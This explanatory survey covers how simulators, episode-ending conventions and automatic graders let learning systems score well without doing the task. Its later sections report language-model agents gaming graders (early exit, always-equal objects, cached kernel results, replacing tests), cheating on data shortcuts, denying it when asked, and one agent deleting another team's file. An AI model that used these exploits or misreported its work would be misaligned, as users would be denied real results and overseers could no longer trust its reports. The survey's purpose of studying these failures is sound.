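Changing another convention to hide the fault can also hurt performance. Limiting PhysX's separation speed to 1 meter per second throughout each attempt lowered LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task from 90 to 50 percent. The smaller cutoff removed the false contacts without this side effect.

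The researchers found far fewer ejections in two benchmarks that use MuJoCo. LIBERO had 2 in 400 attempts and the other had 5 in 300, all below 1.6 meters per second. However, in 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting positions, objects were partly inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushed them out before the policy acted, and the policy the researchers tested did about equally well with or without the overlap.

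SimuGuard's flags still need human review. In two other benchmarks, people judged fewer than a third of the flagged events they checked to be real errors.

### Forces from nowhere

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, where they could move boxes, ramps and walls. Dharna and colleagues recount that in an early version with no edge to the playground, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. Baker's team added a boundary and a penalty for going too far away.

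Much later in training, the seekers learned to "surf" by climbing onto a box, grabbing it and moving across the playground on it, high enough to get over the hiders' walls. A real person standing on a box can't drag it along, because their feet push back on it as hard as their hands pull. But the agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so no opposing force acted on the box.

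The hiders exploited the contact physics by pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the boundary wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Speed limits can also introduce artificial forces. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera et al., 2026) describes training a two-wheeled robot in Isaac Sim, which uses the PhysX engine. When the researchers limited how fast the robot's parts could move or turn, they found that the engine enforced the limit by adding external forces.

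A real bicycle can only steady itself by pushing against the ground or moving its own mass, so an outside force at the right moment could be very useful. As a precaution, the researchers turned the limits off so that the policy couldn't exploit them, and instead ended the training attempt when joints moved too fast. They don't report that a policy ever exploited the limits.

Two other conventions changed. The simulator updated the physics 500 times a second instead of 200, and it represented the tires as smooth rings instead of cylinders made of flat pieces. The smooth tires made tight turns more stable but slowed the simulation by about 20 percent.

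### Default values for missing properties

A simulated robot needs values for many physical properties, and users don't always enter them all. One such property is *rotor inertia*, the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed. Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, sets it to zero by default.

In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym to walk on its hind legs and then tested the policy in MuJoCo. They note that the default inertia of zero "causes failure" in MuJoCo. This could mean that the policy fails if it was trained with zero, or that it fails when MuJoCo uses zero. The second reading fits their results better, because they trained the policy with zero and it did not fail in any of the reported MuJoCo tests, which used 0.002 to 0.005 kg·m².

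The paper doesn't explain the failure, but integration could be responsible. Suppose a lower leg has an inertia of 0.001 kg·m² and its controller resists movement with a damping of 0.5 newton-meters for every radian per second. If the simulator calculates this resistance once per 5-millisecond step, each step multiplies the joint's speed by

1 − (0.5 × 0.005)/0.001 = −1.5

With zero rotor inertia, the joint reverses direction at every step and gets faster each time. A rotor inertia of 0.005 raises the total inertia to 0.006, so each step multiplies the joint's velocity by about 0.58 and the motion dies away. Physics engines handle velocity-dependent forces differently, so zero rotor inertia could be harmless in one engine and make the simulation unstable in another.

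Even with a workable value, the policy didn't transfer perfectly. Under the standard test conditions, it kept to the requested forward and sideways speeds about equally well in both simulators, but its squared error in turning speed was about three times as large in MuJoCo. Some of its skill depended on the simulator in which it had trained, although it hadn't exploited anything.

A default can also describe an object that would be hard to build. The Ant, a four-legged robot in a popular set of reinforcement learning tasks called Gymnasium, is about 75 centimeters tall but weighs only 0.9 kilograms. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a real version at a third of the size, and it weighed 1.2 kilograms. At full size, the same construction would weigh about 27 times as much, or more than 30 kilograms.

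### Learned simulators

In an ordinary physics engine, someone wrote a rule, good or bad, for each awkward case. A *learned simulator* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. It still produces a prediction for situations unlike any in the recordings, but nobody chose what that prediction should be.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an early exploit of this kind in 2018. They trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues recount that the policy learned to move in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the policy could make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

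Nothing in the real game works like this. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the policy could see the network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The policy could therefore look for movements that disturbed the network's predictions, and it ended up in situations that the training data didn't cover, so the predictions were wrong.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found a similar problem while examining the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Its developers had released one trained model and a 200-second recording of simulated walking (10,000 time steps). Singh rebuilt the system, trained new simulators on the recording, and then trained walking policies inside them.

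Singh built a separate model of the robot in MuJoCo to test the policies. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 attempts, and a policy that Singh trained in the developers' released simulator fell in 10 percent. Three policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell every time, even though they had earned higher scores in training (between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07).

Much of this is because the robot never falls in the recording, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no examples of them to learn from. Inside the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 attempts (0.2 percent) ended in a fall. When Singh gave these simulators the true movements leading up to real falls, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases.

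The policies also moved far outside the recorded data. By Singh's measure, their simulated movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the data as those of the developers' policy. That far from the data, a movement that would tip over a real robot could keep earning points for walking.

A common defense, which the developers use, is to train several predictors and penalize the policy where they disagree, since disagreement suggests a situation unlike the training data. When Singh applied this method to a simulator trained on the short recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every test.

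Singh then generated 6 million time steps of more varied data, including noisy and random motion. In a simulator trained on this data, the penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated attempt almost immediately. This result doesn't rule out that broader data could help, because Singh found two mistakes in the training setup, one of which meant that the network was trained on only about a tenth of the data.

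The usual accuracy tests didn't show which simulators were safe to use. They measure how well a simulator predicts recorded movements, but a policy in training soon tries movements that aren't in the recordings. In another experiment, Singh trained the released simulator a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 modified versions predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than before, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

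Running the developers' trusted policy inside each simulator was more informative. Ranking the simulators by how well that policy followed commands gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well the policies trained in them walked, with a correlation of about 0.8. This was a secondary test, and Singh's main comparisons were inconclusive. All the simulators were close variants of the released one, so the test may have measured little more than how much each differed from it. The test also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

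## Episode boundaries and control limits in reinforcement learning

Singh's policy learned to end its attempts early because penalties stopped when an attempt ended. Most reinforcement learning software has this convention, assigning a value of zero to everything after the end of an *episode*, meaning one attempt at a task.

To see why this matters, suppose an agent earns rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Its *return* is

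G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The *value* of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there. Many algorithms learn values by *bootstrapping*, which means using the estimate for the next state to correct the estimate for the current one. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the new target is

- r + γV(s′) if the episode continues
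- r if it ends

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of +1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a reward of −1 per step forever is worth −100. Ending the episode is worth 0. So an agent that earns +1 per step should keep the episode going as long as it can, and an agent that earns −1 should end it as soon as it can, even by crashing.

In an endless task with discount factor γ, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the best policy doesn't change. If episodes can end, the constant adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of a policy that lasts T steps, which can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. Balancing forever is worth 100, and falling after ten steps is worth about 9.6. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, these returns become −100 and about −9.6, and the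 robot does best by falling immediately.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested this on a cart that balances a double pendulum. One version of the task had only positive rewards, and the other had only negative rewards. The table shows average scores over 12 training runs for two algorithms and two physics engines.

| Algorithm and engine | Zero after the end, positive rewards | Zero after the end, negative rewards | Kobayashi's fix, positive rewards | Kobayashi's fix, negative rewards |
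|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based, MuJoCo | 5,501 | 36 | 8,003 | 6,020 |
| PPO-based, PyBullet | 8,341 | 141 | 5,976 | 6,630 |
| SAC-based, MuJoCo | 8,662 | 36 | 9,358 | 8,132 |
| SAC-based, PyBullet | 7,458 | 140 | 9,043 | 9,125 |

When rewards were negative and everything after the end of an episode counted as zero, every run learned to drop the pendulum. Scores hardly varied between runs, so this was not bad luck.

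Kobayashi's fix replaces the zero with the network's own estimate for the final state, minus a correction that is never negative, so ending always looks somewhat worse than carrying on. This is backwards for a task that ends in success, but Kobayashi argues that it only leads to some extra exploration. Without the correction, the PPO-based algorithm scored just 1,031 and 61 in MuJoCo.

### Imitation learning

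A designer who writes a reward by hand can at least see whether it is positive or negative. In *adversarial imitation learning*, the reward comes from a second network, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert and not from the policy. The policy earns more when D is high. Two formulas are common:

- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D, which is always negative

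Both reward functions favor expert-like actions. But because ending the episode is worth zero, the first also encourages the policy to prolong it (*survival bias*), and the second encourages the policy to end it early (*termination bias*).

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with a task that an expert finishes in two steps. A policy could collect the reward for the first step twice by going back and repeating it before finishing, even if the backward step earns nothing. With γ = 0.99 and the paper's example discriminator values, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06.

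The incentive is much stronger if the policy never finishes. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) consider a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and nothing for any other. A policy could copy the expert until the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This earns a higher return than finishing when the discount factor γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the endless loop returns about 50R, compared with R for the final step.

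The bias can also make a failed method look successful. Kostrikov's team trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always returned 0.5. The policy got the same positive reward for every action, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a constant reward for staying in the episode was enough to teach it some balance. In this test, it beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

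Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator score the ends of episodes too. They added an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave, to the end of each finished episode in both the agent's experience and the expert's demonstrations, and marked it with an extra input. If experts usually finish the task, the discriminator learns to score the absorbing state as expert-like, and the policy earns reward for reaching it. In a task with a simulated robot arm, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected version learned quickly.

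The repair works less well if an episode can end in several ways. In one of Jena's grid worlds, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, and the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. The absorbing state looks the same in both cases, so a policy can fail the task and still earn the reward for finishing. In the three test worlds with endings other than success, the repaired method settled on poor policies.

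Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. With a perfect discriminator, a policy that loops then loses as much reward on each wrong action as it gains on each right one. But early in training, a discriminator can easily identify the policy's clumsy actions, so nearly all rewards are negative and the policy again gets more reward by ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem.

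It seems to explain the results in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021). In the table, a score of about 1 means performance equal to the expert's.

| Task | Can it end before the time limit? | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
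| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The choice of reward formula hardly matters in the two tasks where the policy can't end the episode early. In the tasks where it can, only the always-positive reward works well. Survival bias would produce these results, since the first four tasks mostly require staying upright. The results are therefore consistent with Kostrikov's findings, although Wang sees a conflict.

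*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the problem into two quick tests. In both, an agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the EarlyTerm+ test and −1 in EarlyTerm−. Two implementations of the same imitation algorithm matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+, so running only one of the tests could have made a bias look like skill.

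### Time limits

Researchers also stop episodes that could have continued, to save time or to give the agent a fresh starting position. If the software treats this cutoff like a fall, it sets the value of future rewards to zero even though nothing has gone wrong.

With a reward of +1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state in an endless run is worth 100. Ten steps before a time limit, the same state appears to be worth 9.6, and one step before, 1. If a policy's observations don't include the time remaining, it is trained on all these targets for identical situations, and its value estimate ends up somewhere between them.

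Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two remedies, depending on what the limit is for.

If the time limit is part of the task, the policy should receive the remaining time as an input. "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which an agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which requires knowing how much time is left. On a set of 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time as an input often improved results, especially without discounting. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

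If a time limit exists only for convenience, the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state as though the episode were continuing. With this change, a Hopper agent trained in episodes of 200 steps then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

Bootstrapping at the time limit also fixed a problem with stored experience, which many algorithms reuse. As a policy changes, it runs out of time in different places, so old records of endings become misleading. In one grid world, larger stores had badly slowed learning, but their size made almost no difference once Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the time limit.

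OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between algorithms and tasks, didn't clearly separate two ways an episode can end. Its successor, Gymnasium, defines *termination* as an ending caused by the state the agent has reached, such as success or failure, and *truncation* as an ending caused by a time limit (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024). The paper gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, a car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, whereas treating the finish as a truncation teaches the agent to drive as if the race will continue, which is safer but slower.

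Having two signals doesn't guarantee that software uses them correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning. Other recent work describes several ways to get it wrong:

- *Using the wrong state.* *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes training legged robots in a simulator that resets itself when time runs out and then returns the first state of the next episode. An algorithm that bootstrapped from that state would give a robot about to fall the value of a fresh start. The remedy is to store the state from just before the reset.
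- *Bootstrapping after a real ending.* The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this makes the agent learn imaginary rewards beyond the end. It includes a short test, which checks that the target for every terminal step equals the immediate reward.
- *Confusing an ending with a gap in the data.* Algorithms often learn from batches that stop in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast reward calculations, therefore treats the edge of a batch separately from termination and truncation.

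Another option is to run the episode past its nominal limit and count the extra rewards. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for how many extra steps are needed. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and the discount factor γ is 0.99, about 460 extra steps keep the error in the discounted return below 1.

Labeling the end of an episode a termination rather than a truncation can change a policy's behavior even when the designer adds no reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a robot policy while an expert watches and can press an emergency stop. The training objective also favored staying close to the original policy. In one test, the researchers set the new reward to zero, so the policy had no apparent reason to change. But they marked each emergency stop as a termination, which cut off any further return.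 The policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Treating stops as truncations removed this incentive.

### Answers that hit the length limit

In reinforcement learning for language models, each answer is an episode and each *token*, a word or piece of a word, is a step. The software sets a maximum length, and an answer that reaches it usually has no final result to grade. A common convention is to score such an answer as wrong.

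*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that penalizing answers cut off by a length limit can also penalize correct reasoning that came before the cutoff. The penalty also pushes the model toward shorter answers. *PAEC* (2026) reports that in training with a limit of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of answers ran over at first, and the share fell as the model adapted.

Answers can get shorter without becoming less accurate. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that training in its environments shortened the average answer to a set of reasoning problems from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens, while accuracy rose. The share of answers cut off at the 32,000-token limit fell from 22.6 to 6.5 percent. The grader gave credit for a cut-off answer if it could find a result in the text.

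Some researchers use the limit deliberately to make answers shorter. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to answers that are both correct and short enough, and 0 to all others. Even when the penalty for long answers is intended, it can have side effects, as *DLER* (2025) found when training with a similar rule. For many hard questions, all 16 sampled answers exceeded the limit and scored zero. Because the method learns by comparing answers to the same question, it learned nothing from these questions. Training concentrated on easy questions, and answers settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000.

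A softer rule is to start the penalty before the limit and increase it gradually:

penalty = λ × (length − safe length)/(maximum length − safe length)

The penalty applies only above the safe length, and λ sets its strength. With a safe length of 12,000 tokens, a maximum of 16,000 and λ = 1, an answer of 15,000 tokens loses 0.75 in reward. The gradual penalty avoids a sudden drop at the limit, though the designer still has to pick a safe length.

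For a language model, treating a length limit as a truncation would mean estimating how an unfinished answer would have turned out. Methods that only compare finished scores don't make this estimate. A common substitute is *masking*, which leaves cut-off answers out of training.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking stabilized training at some stages, but penalizing cut-off answers worked better in the last stage of math training. All four reported test scores were 1.2 to 2.9 points higher with the penalty. Three of these advantages shrank when the models could write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so part of the benefit probably came from learning to finish in time.

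*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that masking helped with short and medium-length reasoning but did little for long problems. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, masking led to longer answers, and most of what it removed was unproductive text. During training, a growing share of the overlong answers repeated themselves without stopping.

Masking might encourage answers that never end, because training makes a wrong answer less likely only if it finishes. A model that often gets a problem wrong could therefore drift toward rambling, although the study doesn't establish that this happened.

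### Boundaries that a policy can cross

The cases so far concerned how to value the future after an episode ends. Some environments have a different kind of boundary, where the episode continues but the rules change.

StarCraft II agents exploited an edge case by letting the game's built-in AI fight for them. The built-in AI was fairly competent, and the agents were rewarded for its victories. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw the rewards rise and thought training was going well. The researchers discovered the problem only when they watched the games.

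The handoff is a reasonable default for a video game, since units that nobody controls would otherwise stand still. During training, however, it gave the agents an expert substitute. Leaving would not have helped them if the units had then stopped moving, or if the built-in AI had played worse than they did early in training.

Simulated humanoids usually learn to walk in episodes that end when the torso drops too low. This cutoff saves computing time and keeps the penalties for thrashing on the ground from obscuring the good steps that came before. It also prevents the policy from learning any way of moving that begins with a fall.

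In a 2024 study, Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff while searching for as many different gaits as possible, which they classified by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The humanoid got close to zero for both feet, which had seemed impossible, by falling over at once and pushing itself along with its hips while holding its torso and hands in the air. The movement was valid in the simulator, and they counted it as a discovery. In an ordinary walking task, it would be an exploit that the cutoff would have prevented.

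Many training setups for the Atari game Q*bert end the episode when the player loses a life. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) instead let the episode continue so that policies could learn strategies spanning several lives. One policy learned to wait at the edge of the platform until an enemy came close and then jump off. The enemy followed and died too, which earned points, and the policy repeated this over and over.

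Accounts differ on why the policy didn't run out of lives. According to the original report, each kill brought enough points for an extra life, while according to a later retelling, the game failed to count the death. Either way, the policy had as many lives after dying as before. If the episode had ended at the first death, the policy could have made the jump only once.

Another Q*bert policy finished the first level, but the game didn't move on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the policy collected points by hopping around until it reached the experiment's limit of 25,000 steps. It scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. The game's own counter went back to zero many times because it can't go above 99,999.

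Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know what triggered the bug, and the policy couldn't trigger it reliably. The same policy got a low score in 22 of 30 tests, each of which began with a random number of steps in which the player did nothing.

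## Test runners and automatic graders

In Q*bert, the game keeps the score. When a policy writes a program, someone has to build separate software to grade it. This software usually works in four steps:

1. It runs the program on test inputs.
2. It collects the output.
3. It compares the output with a reference answer or a rule.
4. It reports the result through an *exit status*, a number that a program passes to the operating system when it stops. By convention, 0 means that nothing went wrong.

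Something can be missing or odd at each step, and the usual convention may make it look like success:

| Step | Convention | What can pass as success |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Freed memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them | An old answer that the program finds in memory |
| Collect | A missing file or empty output isn't an error | No output at all |
| Compare | An object can define what it is equal to | An object that claims to equal every answer |
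| Report | An exit status of 0 means success | A program that stops before the tests run |

A harness that reads only the exit status can't distinguish a program that passed every test from one that exited with status 0 before the first test. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists this early exit among the known ways for a coding model to earn a reward without fixing anything.

By convention, languages such as Python normally evaluate a == b by calling a method belonging to a. If a is the submitted answer, whoever wrote it can make that method return true for every b.

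Even a grader that compares plain numbers can be exploited. If it fails an answer only when the error is greater than 0.001, it will pass NaN, which is probably the value that was exploited in Feldt's simulator. The designer can prevent this by passing an answer only when its error is below 0.001.

### GenProg's shortcuts

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. The user supplies tests, and each candidate's score is the number it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which GenProg passed the tests without repairing the program.

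When MIT Lincoln Lab tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. A list is in order if no item is larger than the one after it, and an empty list has no items to violate this rule. Logicians accept the same convention, so the check was correct but incomplete.

Rejecting empty lists would not have been enough, because the list 7, 7, 7 is also in order. A sorting program must return the same items it received, in order. The test writers probably left out a check that the items were the same because no human programmer would repair a sorting program by throwing away the data.

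In another experiment, the grader compared each program's output with target answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. The grader treated the missing files as a perfect match, so that program and all the others in the population got top scores.

A third project limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. The researchers eventually fixed such problems by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behavior, and GenProg then produced real repairs.

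### Kernels that skip the work

Many recent cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Benchmarks test whether a language model can write a kernel that gives the same results as PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, but runs faster. The best-known benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 problems.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench left the correct answers in GPU memory, so a kernel could pass by reading beyond the memory meant for it instead of doing the calculation.

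*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes other kernels that did the calculation once, during the correctness check, and returned the saved result during the timed runs. They identified the input by its address in memory. The benchmark now shifts the data by 256 bytes before each timed run, so the address never matches.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports the same trick during reinforcement learning. A saved result could be wrong if the old address held new numbers, but it sometimes passed because the grader allowed a small error at each position. Another submission returned an object that delayed the calculation until something read the result, after the timer had stopped. The fix was to accept only standard PyTorch tensors (arrays of numbers) whose data is already in memory. Such a rule also excludes objects that define their own equality.

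Test inputs can also make a shortcut possible. ReLU is a common operation that changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones alone. KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so ReLU never changed them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the same dimensions as the test input. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup.

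Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Shortcuts that work only for a specific input distribution affected 11.6 percent of problems. They also removed three problems whose correct output was always zero.

With all the corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from correcting a default setting, not from the hidden tests. The original benchmark ran PyTorch without a faster mode for multiplying matrices, so a kernel could score as faster than PyTorch just by turning that mode on.

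It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because it never varied the inputs' dimensions or memory layout. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the dimensions fixed, since writing a kernel for one size is a normal way to make it faster. Both positions are reasonable, but a benchmark should state which sizes a kernel has to handle.

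Some kernels contribute nothing to the answer. In *Kevin* (2025), a model in training wrapped a broken kernel in code that switched to PyTorch's version if an error occurred. PyTorch's answer was correct, so the model got credit. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that ran a custom kernel but ignored its result, or defined one and never used it.

### Scoring well by doing nothing

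τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can serve customers, for example by changing an airline booking. Some requests are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, which leaves the booking database as it was, so the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success.

An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. The grader could distinguish a refusal from silence only by also checking what the agent told the customer.

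WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, had a similar gap. A language model graded answers to questions whose correct answer was "N/A", and it accepted an empty reply.

A do-nothing agent is therefore a useful baseline that takes almost no effort to run. If it scores 38 percent, either many tasks reward inaction or the grader is broken. It won't reveal every problem of this kind, though. On τ-bench, for example, an agent could also raise its score by listing every possible answer.

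### Rules that only list the answers

Graders can also be too lenient about the form of an answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

The grader checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for every train in the problem. A model could therefore pass by listing each train's direction, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". The switches in formula search similarly each store the answer for one training point. Some models disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1", which names particular cars instead of describing their properties.

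The researchers caught these answers by renaming the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works afterward, but a rule about train 0 fails because there is no longer a train 0. Renaming wouldn't catch a list that identified each train by a full description of its cars.

GPT-5 and other models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic graders used the shortcut regularly, while models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained this way, including GPT-4o, never did. The shortcut was more common on harder problems, appearing 40 times in the ten easiest levels and 458 times in the ten hardest. For GPT-5 mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

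These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that training caused the difference. In a more convincing controlled experiment, the researchers trained two copies of one model, changing only the grader. With the original grader, a gap between the model's scores before and after renaming the objects opened partway through training and kept growing. With a grader that renamed the objects, the gap stayed close to zero.

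### Shortcuts in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put the shortcut in the data instead of the grader. They asked seven AI agents to build prediction models and get the best possible score on a public test set. A hidden test set without the shortcut showed whether gains on the public set were real.

In one task, each row of data belonged to a user or device, and the value to predict was

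value = part that depends on the features + fixed offset for that user + noise

The same users appeared in the training and public test data. An agent could learn a user's offset by averaging that user's training values, but this didn't help with the new users in the hidden set. In the second task, the public test rows had near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an honest solution would score about 50 percent accuracy.

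Two language models classified 57.1 percent of runs as cheating. The rate was 82.5 percent with repeated users, 72.5 percent with near-copies and 16.3 percent with coin flips.

In half the runs, the prompt warned against shortcuts of this kind, including overlap between users. The warning lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference.

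The 54.0 percent figure is more informative because agents had less excuse for using the shortcut after being warned. Without the warning, the instructions asked for the best public score, and averaging a user's earlier values is a sensible method if the same users will return. The judges' definition of cheating also covered ordinary optimization that happened to fit a flawed test.

More forceful prompts can work better. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when the prompt listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more often with anti-cheating instructions than without them.

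### Exploiting a convention and tampering with the grader

A program that returns an empty list benefits from how the grader works without changing it. Tampering means changing part of the grader, such as its tests, timer or reference answers. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by replacing the tests, without solving any task.

GenProg's deletion of the target answers was tampering, but it worked only because the grader counted a missing file as a match. Denying access to the files would have prevented the deletion, but the faulty rule would still have applied if a file had gone missing for another reason.

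Studies of cheating often combine exploits of arbitrary conventions with other kinds of cheating. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offer opportunities to skip a verification step, infer an answer from nearby information or tamper with the scoring. An overall cheating rate from such a test doesn't show how much cheating better conventions would prevent.

Learning to exploit a grader may also change a model's behavior in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training. The exploits included exiting the program early and returning an object that compares as equal to everything. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious requests and attempt sabotage. When the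 training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study doesn't show how often a model would develop these habits by itself. The habit also spread in a separate project, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, where a model trained on exploits that did little harm cheated much more often on tasks where the harm was serious.

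### Is the grader or the model at fault?

One view is that these results mainly show that the graders were badly designed. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should be secure by design and identify eight recurring flaws. The train experiment supports this view, since changing the grader alone prevented the shortcut.

But many agents seem to know that their solution isn't what the user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited scoring bugs, yet disavowed such strategies when asked. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

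In a study by Prasad and colleagues, agents noticed shortcuts much more often than they questioned whether they were valid. Six of the seven agents showed signs of awareness in at least 88 percent of their cheating runs, but the definition of awareness was broad and included describing the shortcut as a good strategy. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it that way in 77.9 percent of its cheating runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent.

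Models also differ greatly on the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which began publishing results in December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a grader. In one example, an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using.

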